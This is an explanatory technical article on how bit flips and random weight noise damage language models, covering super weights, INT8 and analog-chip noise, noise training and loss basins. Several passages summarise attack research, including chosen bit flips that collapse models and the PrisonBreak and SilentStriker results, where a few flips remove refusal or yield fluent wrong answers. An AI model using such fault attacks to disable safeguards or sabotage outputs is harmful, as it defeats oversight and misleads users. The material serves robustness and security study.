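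### Estimating the damage from one weight

Running a model once for every possible flip would take far too long, so researchers often estimate the harm instead. Let L be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a language model it is usually the natural logarithm of perplexity. If one weight changes by Δw, then

ΔL ≈ g·Δw + ½h·(Δw)²

Here g is the gradient, or how fast the loss rises as the weight increases, and h is the curvature, or how fast the gradient changes. Training pushes the average gradient toward zero, so in a well-trained model the curvature term can matter more than the gradient term. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) cites Optimal Brain Damage, a method for deciding which weights to delete, as an example of the curvature approach.

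The formula works well for small changes but can fail for large ones. If g is 0.01 and h is 1, a rounding error of 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.00001. If an exponent flip changes the same weight by 65.5, the formula predicts an increase of more than 2,100, although a model that assigns equal probability to 128,000 tokens has a loss of only 11.8. The formula can also wrongly predict that the flip will improve the model, as it does when g is −0.01 and h is zero.

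An estimate based on the slope and curvature at the weight's current value fails for an exponent flip because it assumes that they hold all the way to the new value, which is too far away. As the weight changes, normalization reaches its cap, attention shares approach 0 or 1, and different tokens rank first, all of which change the slope. Datta and colleagues express the condition in relative terms: if a weight w becomes w(1 + ε), the gradient alone gives a good estimate only when ε is small, because the remaining error grows with ε². A 1% change has an ε of 0.01, while flipping the top exponent bit in FP16 has an ε of 65,535.

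The estimate can help find vulnerable weights even when it gets the size of the damage wrong. Datta and colleagues multiplied each weight by its gradient and set the weights with the most extreme products to zero. Zeroing a weight is also a large change, with an ε of −1. Zeroing about 1,500 of the 3 billion weights in LLaMA3.2-3B brought its scores on most tests close to zero. Zeroing the same number chosen by value or gradient alone did much less harm.

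The same kind of damage can cause both obvious failures and errors that are easy to miss. After losing 8,000 weights, Qwen3-4B repeated the name "Greg" endlessly in one answer. In another, it wrote a fluent solution to a math problem but divided the money among three siblings instead of four.

### Super weights

Some large language models stop working if they lose a single weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight in an early down projection of Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity on a standard test text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, average accuracy on seven other tests fell from 70% to 35%, and the model wrote gibberish. When they kept that weight and removed 7,000 others with the largest magnitudes, perplexity rose only to 6.08. They called weights like this one super weights and found between one and six in each model they listed.

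A super weight is an exception to the rule that shrinking a weight is much safer than enlarging it. A single bit flip could have nearly the same effect as removing the weight. For example, flipping the second-highest exponent bit of an FP16 weight of 0.8 makes it 256 times smaller.

The network depends on a large value that the super weight helps create. The super weight multiplies an activation that is already large, and the product enters the residual stream as a massive activation. Sun and colleagues found that normalization turns the affected tokens into nearly constant vectors, which act like extra parameters. Many attention heads focus heavily on these tokens regardless of the text. Removing the super weight from Llama-7B shrank the massive activation by 75%, so later layers no longer received the value they were trained to use.

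Yu and colleagues then removed the super weight but restored the massive activation by hand. This recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also affect the output in other ways. They also saw probability shift toward very common tokens. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", intact Llama-7B gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but the damaged model's most likely next token was "the", at 9.0%.

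Researchers still disagree about how massive activations arise. Sun and colleagues' account assumes that a nonlinear function in the feed-forward part leaves its input almost unchanged for the tokens where they occur. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this holds for only a few models. Sun and colleagues also found that different design choices can suppress massive activations without making a model worse at language, which suggests that models don't need this weak point.

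### Do all models have super weights?

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) concluded that the effect is not universal. In five of the ten models they tested, they removed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed, and all five collapsed. Perplexity rose from 13 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B, for example, and became infinite in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the other five, including Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B, removing two weights made almost no difference.

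The two groups aren't comparable, however. Yu and colleagues found super weights by looking for spikes in both the input and output of a down projection. For the five models that survived, Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest-magnitude down-projection weights. Yu and colleagues had already shown that thousands of large weights can be unimportant. The new results confirm that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, but they don't show that these five models lack super weights.

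Mixture-of-experts models provide better evidence of a real difference. For the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill* (2025), Andrew Wesel searched several of them for activation spikes and set the suspect weights to zero. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text. The test was small, and some spikes remained in the other models after the removals, so the search may have missed important weights. Wesel suggests that most mixtures spread work too evenly among experts for one weight to become essential, but he did not test this.

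The three weights that disabled Qwen3-MoE are in three experts that other researchers had already identified as critical. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B makes it produce repetitive, uninformative text. These experts generate the model's massive activations. Most random faults may have no visible effect because they are in inactive experts, but this does not protect the model from a fault in an expert that the whole model relies on.

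How serious the damage appears also depends on the test. Without its super weights, Qwen3-MoE wrote nonsense in conversation but still scored above chance on multiple-choice questions. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose 4,400-fold, while accuracy on a four-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Multiple-choice tests compare the model's scores for a few fixed answers, so a model that can no longer write a coherent sentence can still score the right answer highest.

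## How much damage random and worst-case bit flips do

A random bit flip in a BF16 model has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting a weight's top exponent bit. The chance that at least one of k random flips does so is 1 − (15/16)^k, which is 6% for one flip, 48% for ten and 96% for 50. A BF16 model with 50 random flips therefore almost certainly contains an enormous weight, even though about 47 of the flips hit other bits.

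### Random flips in floating-point models

An enormous weight usually ruins a model, but not always. For example, it may sit in an expert that the router never picks. When Galil and colleagues flipped one random top exponent bit in the first five blocks of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model's score on 50 math questions fell from 78% to 6%.

Random sign flips did much less harm. The same model still scored 70% after 27 of them. After 100, two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron Nano 8B, lost six points and two points respectively. On a 50-question test, two points is one question, so chance could explain losses this small.

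An average over many random flips hides the difference between harmless and ruinous ones. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipping one random weight bit while an FP16 model processed the prompt lowered the average ARC score of three models from 76.3% to 74.9%. Each injection used a new random location, so the average covers thousands of different flips. The same drop would occur if one flip in 37 reduced the model to guessing among four answers and the other 36 had no effect. One random flip in 16 hits the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight, so even in this extreme case, fewer than half of those hits would be ruinous. That is plausible because such a hit enlarges an FP16 weight far less than a BF16 one.

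Huang, Di and Li found the largest average loss on a coding test rather than a multiple-choice one. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) reports that this ranking reverses after raw scores are corrected, with models losing more on two-option tests. Raw scores can mislead partly because guessing gets half of a yes-or-no test right, so a model can lose only the points it scores above 50%.

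Measured against that floor, activation flips at the first token reduced the models' ability by 13% on BoolQ, the yes-or-no test, and by 9% on HumanEval, the coding test. Weight flips during prompt processing reduced it by 5% on BoolQ and 10% on HumanEval. On these two tests, damage to stored weights therefore follows the original order, with the larger loss on HumanEval.

### Random flips in INT8 models

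INT8 models survive far more random flips than BF16 models. Liu and Chen flipped each bit of OPT-125M's INT8 weights with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The model's linear layers have about 85 million weights, or 680 million bits, so each trial flipped about 204,000 bits. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials. It passed 100, which Liu and Chen counted as a collapse, in 26 trials (5.2%), and reached 6,442 in the worst one. This collapse rate is about the same as the chance that a single random flip in a BF16 model hits a top exponent bit.

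If every collapse came from a single bad bit, like the ones Liu and Chen traced, the number N of such bits satisfies 1 − (1 − 0.0003)^N = 0.052, so N is about 180 out of 680 million. This estimate is rough, but it explains why flipping so many bits usually had so little effect.

The experiment flipped bits in the integers but not in the scale factors. With one FP32 scale per output channel, OPT-125M has about 83,000 scales, and the same error rate would have flipped the top exponent bit in about 25 of them in each trial. The model would then probably have collapsed nearly every time. INT8's tolerance of random flips therefore depends on separate protection for the scales.

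### Error rates and model size

Researchers measure random bit flips either by their number or by the bit error rate, the share of stored bits that flip. The choice affects whether larger models look safer than smaller ones. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) reports that 5,000 flips cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 4.8%, while a 70-billion-parameter model kept 58.4%. However, 5,000 flips affect a much smaller share of the larger model. At the same bit error rate, the larger model would get about 47 times as many flips as the smaller one.

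In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the weights of three reasoning models solving competition math problems and several coding models writing programs. They tested error rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴, and some of the larger models began to degrade at lower rates than smaller ones.

Wen and colleagues sorted the bad answers into four types: faulty reasoning in well-formed text, switching between languages, stopping too early, and garbled tokens. Faulty reasoning was most common at low error rates, and garbled tokens were most common at high ones. The change was abrupt in the coding models, where every bad answer was garbled above an error rate of 10⁻⁹.

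Flips in top exponent bits could explain where this change happens. A model with 7 billion BF16 weights has 112 billion bits. At a rate of 10⁻¹⁰, about 11 of them flip, and there is about a 50% chance that at least one is a top exponent bit. At 10⁻⁹, about 112 flip, and the chance is over 99.9%.

The results at the lowest rates are less convincing. At 10⁻¹², the same model would average 0.11 flips per trial, so about nine trials in ten would have no flips. Undamaged models also make mistakes on competition problems, so some of the "faulty reasoning" was probably not caused by bit flips.

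Flips in the attention and feed-forward parts caused the earliest and sharpest losses, while the embedding table, which turns each token into its first list of activations, tolerated much higher error rates. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the model uses the table only once per token. Another likely reason is that each row of the table belongs to one token, so an error there has no effect until that token appears.

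### Chosen flips in image classifiers

Security researchers look for the most harmful flips rather than typical ones, and they have known since 2019 that very few can do serious damage. That year, Sanghyun Hong and colleagues simulated single flips in image classifiers in *Terminal Brain Damage*. As Lin, Qu and Saileshwar recount in *GPUHammer* (2025), flipping a top exponent bit from 0 to 1 could cut accuracy by up to 99%. Almost half the weights were vulnerable, so an attacker who could hit the right bit hardly needed to choose the weight.

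Integer weights have no exponent bits, so attacks on quantized classifiers took more flips. Also in 2019, Rakin, He and Fan eliminated 99.7% of the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with a small number of chosen flips. Galil and colleagues describe this result but give the number of flips as 11 in one place and 5 in another. They later caused almost the same loss by flipping a single sign bit.

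Galil and colleagues also compared chosen and random sign flips in 48 image classifiers. Ten chosen flips made 43 of the classifiers lose more than 60% of their accuracy. Even 100,000 random flips had no consistent effect on many of them, but 16 lost at least half their accuracy.

### Chosen flips in language models

Current language models are just as vulnerable. Galil and colleagues reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron Nano 8B to 0% accuracy on the 50 math questions by flipping one chosen top exponent bit in each. When they flipped sign bits instead, two flips lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B from 78% to 0%, four lowered Qwen3-4B from 86% to 4%, and 17 lowered Nemotron Nano from 94% to 0%.

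The two sign flips in Qwen3-30B-A3B were in the down projections of two different experts. A damaged expert can ruin an answer even if it processes few of the tokens. In one test with an exponent flip, the damaged expert processed only about 4% of the tokens, but the answer was gibberish from the start, although its first few tokens did not use that expert. Some of the prompt tokens had used it, and later tokens drew on the corrupted results through attention.

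A bit flip can also ruin a model without giving the weight an unusual value. In *SBFA*, Guo and colleagues allowed only flips that kept the weight within its layer's existing range. One such flip reduced each of their seven BF16 models to 0% on both MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, and SST-2, which asks whether a review is positive or negative. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each score is based on 100 questions, but a fall from around 70% or 90% to zero is far too large to be chance.

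Guo and colleagues found between 7 and 62 bit flips per model and test that could each push the score below chance. Larger models did not consistently have fewer such flips. Quantizing the models to INT8 helped somewhat. When they flipped only the integers, a single flip could push the score below chance in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test. When they could also flip the parameters that quantization leaves in floating point, one flip was enough in all 14.

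A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe, because other flips may do more damage. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen-1.8B scored 94% on SST-2 after 500 sign flips, but they reduced the same model's score to 0% with one flip. Wang and colleagues compared five methods of choosing single flips in INT8 models, testing 64 flips from each. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity stayed below 100 after every flip chosen by one method, but rose above 1,000 after 61 of the flips chosen by another.

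Gemma-2-2B was the most robust model in that comparison. Only three of the 320 flips chosen for it cut its accuracy by at least half. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because its activations have less extreme outliers, but they did not test this. The methods used to choose the flips may instead have missed its most sensitive bits.

### One flip on a real GPU

Most experiments simulate a fault by editing a copy of the weights in software, but Lin and colleagues caused real flips in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, with its error correction turned off. They tested five image classifiers with FP16 weights. Flipping a top exponent bit reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, about the same as guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other four classifiers fell to about 0.1% or less. Flips in mantissa bits had little effect, leaving ResNet-50 at 80.24%.

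The 0.08% was the worst result of 50 tries, each with the flip in a different weight. An attacker would need far fewer tries, because after eight the worst result so far was already a loss of more than 99%, averaged over the five classifiers. This fits the 2019 finding that a large share of weights are vulnerable when the right bit is flipped.

Lin and colleagues saw no flips on two other GPUs, an A100 and an RTX 3080, and they did not test language models. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, report that researchers have since shown flips similar to the A6000's on a second workstation GPU, the A4000.

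### Harmless flips

Most flips have no noticeable effect. *LM-Fix* (2025) describes a detector that caught nearly all single flips in language models. The few it missed were mostly in the lowest bits of a weight and left perplexity essentially unchanged. They could still have changed an occasional token when the top candidates had nearly equal scores, since one changed token may barely affect perplexity.

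*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) used a stricter test, comparing the full text of each answer. It flipped bits in the arithmetic of an 8-billion-parameter medical model rather than in its stored weights. Flips in the lowest 24 bits of a 32-bit running total did not change the answers.

### Visibly broken output

A badly damaged model often repeats itself. After two sign flips, Qwen3-30B-A3B responded to a math problem by repeatedly offering to help with the solution. After four flips chosen by a different method, it kept stating that it was a student. An exponent flip produced gibberish in several languages. A user would notice these failures at once because none of them resembles an ordinary math mistake.

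The 0% scores in *SBFA* probably also mean that the damaged models stopped giving usable answers. Guessing on MMLU gives a score of about 25%, and Guo and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly. Checking the size of the weights would not detect these flips, but asking a single test question probably would.

A multiple-choice score can make such a failure look moderate even when it would be obvious to anyone reading the output. For 60 of the 64 flips that one method chose in Llama-2-7B, the model's most likely next token on at least 90% of questions was something other than A, B, C or D, often a line break or blank space. Yet 63 of the 64 flips reduced accuracy by less than half. Llama-2-7B scored only 47.1% before any flip, so even falling to the 25% expected from guessing would be a relative loss of just 47%.

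Visible collapse comes mainly from flips in exponent bits. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) classified 2,400 flips in BF16 values in the KV cache by their effects. The top exponent bit caused about 72% of the collapses, and other high exponent bits caused the rest. No flip in a mantissa or sign bit caused one. This suggests that random sign flips rarely cause collapse, but the result may not apply to weights, because cached values are activations. The chosen sign flips in Qwen3-30B-A3B show that changing the sign of certain weights can have a very large effect.

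### Fluent but wrong

Some flips change a model's answers without making them look strange. Wang and colleagues found at least 14 single flips in Llama-2-7B that each made the model give the same answer, usually A, to more than half of the MMLU questions, while its accuracy fell by less than 10%. This is possible because the model was already close to guessing on many questions, so switching those answers to A loses some points and gains others. A company that tracked only the average score could easily miss the change, but it could detect it by counting how often the model chose each letter.

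Checking only a model's final answer can miss damage to its explanation. In the medical model, flips in the top eight bits of the running total changed the final answer in only 5.8% of 86 trials but changed the text in 84.9%. The model gave its answer letter early, before the error had much time to grow. A change in the text is not necessarily an error, however, and the test did not measure the quality of the medical content.

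Yamamoto and Matsuura measured how often a changed answer is wrong. In Qwen3-8B, they flipped the highest mantissa bit or the sign bit of values in the part of the KV cache that stores the opening instructions shared by all requests. None of these flips made the model incoherent. The table gives the results of the mantissa flips per 1,000 answers that were right before the flip.

| Test | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong |
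|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (programming) | 130 | 3 |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 5 | 3 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice with reasoning) | 640 | 38 |

A programming answer can change in many ways and still work, while a short factual answer that changes is usually wrong. The number of changed answers is therefore a poor measure of harm unless the task is known. Sign flips gave almost the same results.

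Almost all the harm fell on questions that the undamaged model sometimes got wrong when asked repeatedly. On TriviaQA, these made up 11% of the questions and accounted for all the harm. The new errors therefore looked like the model's usual ones, which makes them hard to spot by reading the output. On MMLU-Pro, however, the model never closed its answer in the required format in nearly half of the cases where mantissa flips did harm, and software could detect this.

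Some of this harm was no worse than ordinary variation. Servers process requests in batches, and changing which requests share a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. Without any bit flip, changing the batch made 1.5% of the MMLU-Pro answers wrong, compared with 3.8% after a flip. Changing the batch also altered 11% of the programming answers but made none of them wrong.

Yamamoto and Matsuura also instructed the model to refuse medical questions. After mantissa flips, 12 of 2,670 replies began with the required refusal but then contained a medical claim, such as linking a stiff neck to a pillow. All 12 were replies to the same two requests, but they came from 11 of the 30 flips. Checking only for a refusal at the start of each reply would have missed them.

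In *TFL*, Guo and colleagues describe an earlier attack, SilentStriker, that uses chosen bit flips to make a model give wrong answers in fluent language. *PrisonBreak* (2024) found that 25 or fewer chosen flips could remove refusal from several language models while leaving their abilities almost intact.

### Accident and attack

The risk of worst-case damage from an accidental flip depends on how many bits could cause it. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128 billion bits in BF16, and Guo and colleagues found 52 flips within the normal range of weights that each ruined its performance on MMLU. A random flip has about one chance in 2.5 billion of hitting one of them. Two random flips would match the pair of sign flips that disabled Qwen3-30B-A3B about once in 10²³ attempts. Someone worried only about accidents can largely ignore such bits, even if many more remain undiscovered, but can't ignore top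 exponent bits, because Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion of them.

Experiments that remove refusal by flipping chosen bits are likewise evidence about attacks. Refusal can depend on very few bits, but random errors would almost never hit the right combination. Only experiments with random damage can show whether it weakens refusal.

Average results are also a poor guide to how much damage an attack can do. After 100 random sign flips, Qwen3-4B answered only three fewer of 50 questions correctly, but four chosen flips reduced its score to nearly zero. An attacker needs only one damaging combination, so the billions of harmless bits don't protect the model.

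Real attackers face limits that worst-case simulations leave out. Lin and colleagues found only eight flippable bits in the parts of the A6000's memory they tested, and only some of these could land on a top exponent bit. These limits hardly matter to an attacker who wants to break a floating-point model, because a flip in the right position would ruin any of many different weights. Removing refusal while keeping the model useful is harder, because the attacker must flip several particular bits without changing the others.

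## What small random noise on every weight does

The average effect of weak random noise depends on a single property of the network, its total curvature, so it is much easier to predict than the effect of an exponent flip.

### The average rise in loss

The earlier estimate of the rise in loss, based on one weight's gradient g and curvature h, extends to noise on every weight. Because the weights also interact, it becomes

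ΔL ≈ Σ gᵢεᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ

Here εᵢ is the noise on weight i, and the second sum runs over every pair of weights, including each weight paired with itself. H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, whose entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the gradient for weight i changes as weight j changes.

Suppose the noise on each weight is independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². Over many draws, the first sum averages to zero. So does the product of the noise on any two different weights. A weight's noise multiplied by itself averages σ², so only the diagonal entries of H remain:

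average ΔL ≈ ½σ² Tr(H)

The trace, Tr(H), is the sum of those diagonal entries, each of which is the curvature of the loss with respect to one weight. Doubling the noise should quadruple the average damage. The gradient doesn't affect the average, but it makes some draws of the noise more damaging than others. This effect is small near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is close to zero.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added noise to a version of GPT-2 with 127 million weights. Their results provide a check on the formula. At σ = 0.01 the loss rose by 0.08, which implies a trace of about 1,600, or 0.000013 per weight. The table uses that trace to predict the other rows.

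| Noise σ | Measured rise in loss | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.08 (used to find the trace) |
| 0.015 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.020 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.025 | 1.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.030 | 3.03 | 0.72 |

The formula works for weak noise but predicts only half the damage at a noise level of 0.02 and a quarter at 0.03. Like the estimate for a single weight, it fails when the changes are large.

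### Flat and sharp minima

A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber observed in 1997 that networks at flat minima tend to do better on new data. Many researchers have since tried to measure flatness, and one common measure is the trace of the Hessian.

Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a serious objection in 2017, which Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021) explain in *Minimum sharpness*. Many networks apply ReLU between layers, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. If someone multiplies all the weights in one layer of such a network by 10 and divides those in the next layer by 10, the network's outputs stay the same. But the curvature falls by a factor of 100 in the first layer and rises by the same factor in the second. If each layer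 started with a trace of 1, the total goes from 2 to about 100, so the same function looks about 50 times sharper.

The rescaled network is more fragile if the noise has the same absolute size in every layer. The usual solution is to measure noise relative to the size of each layer's weights. The noise in the first layer then grows tenfold and the noise in the second shrinks tenfold, which exactly offsets the change in curvature. Ibayashi and colleagues instead use the lowest total trace that any such rescaling can reach. For D layers, this is D times the D-th root of the product of the layers' traces, which gives 2 for both versions of the example.

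Published values of σ are hard to compare because some are absolute and others are relative to the size of the weight. An absolute σ of 0.005 changes a weight of 0.02 by about 0.005, a quarter of its size, while a relative σ of 0.15 changes it by only about 0.003.

### Random noise and the worst direction

As with bit flips, good average accuracy under random noise gives little protection against an attacker. An attacker can put the whole change into the most harmful direction, while random noise of the same total size is spread over every direction in which the weights can move.

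Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, showed that if each weight in the final layer changes by at most ε, the margin between two options can shrink by at most 2ε times the sum of the sizes of the incoming activations. With 4,096 activations of size 1 and an ε of 0.01, this worst-case limit is about 82. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically changes the same margin by only about 0.9, because the individual changes mostly cancel out.

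Chen and colleagues found the same contrast in three language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The models tolerated some random noise, but they lost every ability the researchers measured when the weights were moved in the worst direction the researchers could find, even at the shortest distance they tried.

### Analog chips

Digital memory keeps almost every weight exact, so noise on all of them usually occurs only in experiments that add it deliberately, but on an analog chip it is present in normal operation. The chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, or how easily current flows through it. Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The memory therefore computes y = Wx, which saves the energy that other chips use to move weights.

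Conductances never exactly match their intended values. *ASSERT* (2026), which draws on measurements from several physical chips, attributes the errors to imprecise programming, leakage, heat and random telegraph noise, in which a cell's current jumps between levels. It also reports that the variance of the error depends on the size of the weight. Converting the analog result back to digital form adds more noise.

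These errors can greatly reduce a language model's accuracy. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, ran the main matrix multiplications on 16 analog chips and everything else on a digital computer. With noise equal to about 15% of each weight, Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 74.8% to 51.2%. The score of LLaDA, a language model of similar size that generates text differently, fell only from 70.2% to 62.8%.

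Llama-3 writes from left to right and cannot change a token once it is written. LLaDA, a diffusion language model, starts with a masked answer and fills in its most confident predictions first, so it can leave uncertain tokens until it has more context. Feng and colleagues tested in simulation whether LLaDA's many rounds of computation average out the noise, and found no consistent advantage from drawing new noise in each round. However, in a small diffusion model, choosing a token eight rounds later cut the mismatch that followed from 0.835 to 0.265. Llama-3 and LLaDA also differ in their training and in the number of worked examples in their prompts, so timing may not explain the whole gap between them.

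### Training with noise

A network can learn to tolerate weight noise if it is trained with noise. Each training step adds random noise to a copy of the weights, computes the loss and gradient for that noisy copy, and uses the gradient to update the clean weights. This minimizes the average loss over noisy copies, which for weak noise is L + ½σ²Tr(H). Training therefore favors weights with both low loss and low total curvature, Tr(H).

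When Chen and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 model this way, noise of σ = 0.03 raised its loss by 0.25, compared with 3.03 for the ordinary version. Without noise, its loss was 3.11, only slightly higher than the ordinary version's 3.05.

The method is old. G. An published a study of noise during training in 1996, when the aim was to make networks do better on new data. Analog chips gave it a second use, and engineers usually matched the training noise to the noise they expected from the chip. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Incorruptible Neural Networks* that the training noise should be stronger. They derive a bound of the form

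noisy test loss ≤ noisy training loss + h(‖w‖² / σ²_train)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and h is a function that increases with its input. The bound applies when the noise is small, noise raises the loss, and σ_train is larger than the noise in use. Raising σ_train increases the training loss but shrinks the second term, so the best value may lie above the expected noise. The bound doesn't give that value, or guarantee that stronger noise will help.

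Researchers tested the idea on ResNet-18, an image classifier, using pictures in 100 categories. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter, a group of weights that produces one output.

| Noise in testing | Trained without noise | Trained with equal noise | Best result with stronger noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.2% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| 0.03 | 72.0% | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| 0.05 | 56.2% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
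| 0.07 | 47.1% | 59.4% | 61.4% |

Most of the benefit comes from training with noise at all. Training with more noise than the expected level adds two points in the last row and less than one in the others. Increasing the noise gradually during training helped more in the hardest case, raising 61.4% to 65.3%, probably because strong noise at the start keeps the network from learning.

Jacobson and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimization, which moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest and then trains from there. It gave higher accuracy than training with random noise when the test noise was weak (79.1% against 77.7%), but lower accuracy when the test noise was strong (53.6% against 61.4%). In simulations of two kinds of analog memory, training with gradually increasing random noise raised accuracy on the noisier one from 65.6% to 74.3%. The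 ordinary network lost no accuracy on the less noisy one, so the small gain from sharpness-aware minimization there reflects a better classifier rather than protection from noise.

Noise on real chips is more complicated than in these tests. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) say in *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware* that most training methods assume simple noise because realistic noise makes gradients too hard to compute. They simulate realistic noise when calculating the outputs but leave it out when calculating the gradients, which improved accuracy on images by up to 5.3%. Noise also changes with temperature, and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) extends noisy training to cover this variation.

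Retraining all of a large model takes a lot of compute, but training a small set of additional weights can recover much of the accuracy lost to noise. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) used this method on Llama 3.1 8B under analog noise, and average accuracy on nine tests rose from about 40% to 60%.

It is unclear whether longer ordinary training makes a network more or less tolerant of noise. In the image classifier, accuracy without noise kept improving, while accuracy under noise peaked early and then declined. Chen and colleagues found that their GPT-2 model became steadily more tolerant as training went on. The difference may be because the classifier was trained on the same small set of pictures many times and began to overfit. But Jacob Springer and others, whom Chen and colleagues cite, found that language models can also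 lose robustness to noise if they are trained for too long.

### Basins in language models

The loss rises smoothly with noise, but test scores can stay flat and then collapse. In Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues found that math accuracy stayed at 84% and general knowledge at 76% until σ passed 0.0015. Coding accuracy fell from 88% to 80% at 0.003, 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. They call the region of stable scores a basin.

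Formally, let S(θ) be the share of a test that a model with weights θ passes. The model has a σ-basin on that test if

S(θ) − average S(θ + ε) ≤ τ

where ε is random noise with standard deviation σ on every weight and τ is a small tolerance. Each ability can have a basin of its own, including refusal of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues give the width for Qwen2.5-7B as 0.003 in some places and 0.01 or 0.03 in others. The smallest figure fits their raw scores best, because coding had already failed completely at 0.006.

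Larger models have wider basins. Qwen2.5-0.5B barely has one, and Qwen2.5-32B's is nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's. Basins tend to be narrower on harder tests.

The flat bottom comes partly from the scoring. A pass-or-fail score drops only when an answer changes from right to wrong, so small changes in probability don't affect it. When Chen and colleagues scored the same model by the probabilities it gave to answers, the basin disappeared and performance changed smoothly. They argue that scoring isn't the whole explanation, because the noisy copies often phrased their answers differently and still got them right. So a copy inside the basin can write different text from the original, even with the same score.

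A basin comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the operator adds fresh noise of strength σ to the weights each time the model runs, and the average score is p. If someone then changes the underlying weights by a total distance D, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the average score stays at or above

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The guarantee holds for any change, including the worst one, because the noise blurs the weights so much that a small shift hardly alters the range of copies in use.

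The guarantee covers very little in practice. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, it falls to 61% at a distance of 0.003 and to 2% at 0.01. Flipping the sign of a single weight of 0.02 moves the weights by 0.04, which is too far for the guarantee to be useful. Random noise of σ = 0.003 on 7 billion weights moves them by about 251. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the weights by 0.071, one of the shortest distances that Chen and colleagues measured. The noise tolerance they observed is therefore much greater than what they can prove, but it applies only to typical directions.

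### Task experts near the pretrained weights

Noise can also improve a model's score on a particular task. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise with σ = 0.005 to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, creating up to 1,000 noisy copies of each model. On GSM8K, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

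The figures for the largest model are only modestly better than chance, since about half the copies would match or beat the original if noise raised and lowered scores equally often. The basins also help explain the trend, because the same absolute noise is too strong for the smallest model, which barely has a basin, but probably leaves the largest model inside its basin.

More surprisingly, the copies had different strengths. Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks in math, programming, story ordering and chemistry. They calculated 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings, which is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. This number increased with model size. Copies that did best on one task tended to do worse on others, and some groups were good at math but poor at chemistry.

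Gan and Isola suggest that training on varied data puts many specialists close to the final weights. In a toy experiment, they trained small networks to continue curves. When the training data included several kinds of curve, adding noise to the weights produced copies that continued the same curve in different ways, but there was almost no variety when the data included only straight lines.

They also turned the finding into a training method, RandOpt, which makes thousands of noisy copies of the model, keeps the 50 that do best on 200 sample questions, and combines their answers by vote. RandOpt often matched standard training methods, but some of the improvement was superficial. For Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, 19.0% of the test answers became correct only because they were now in the required format, while 12.3% became correct because the model solved a problem it had previously got wrong. A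 follow-up, *Modular Norm RandOpt* (2026), scales the noise to suit the network's architecture instead of using the same strength everywhere.

### Can noise on the scores do the same?

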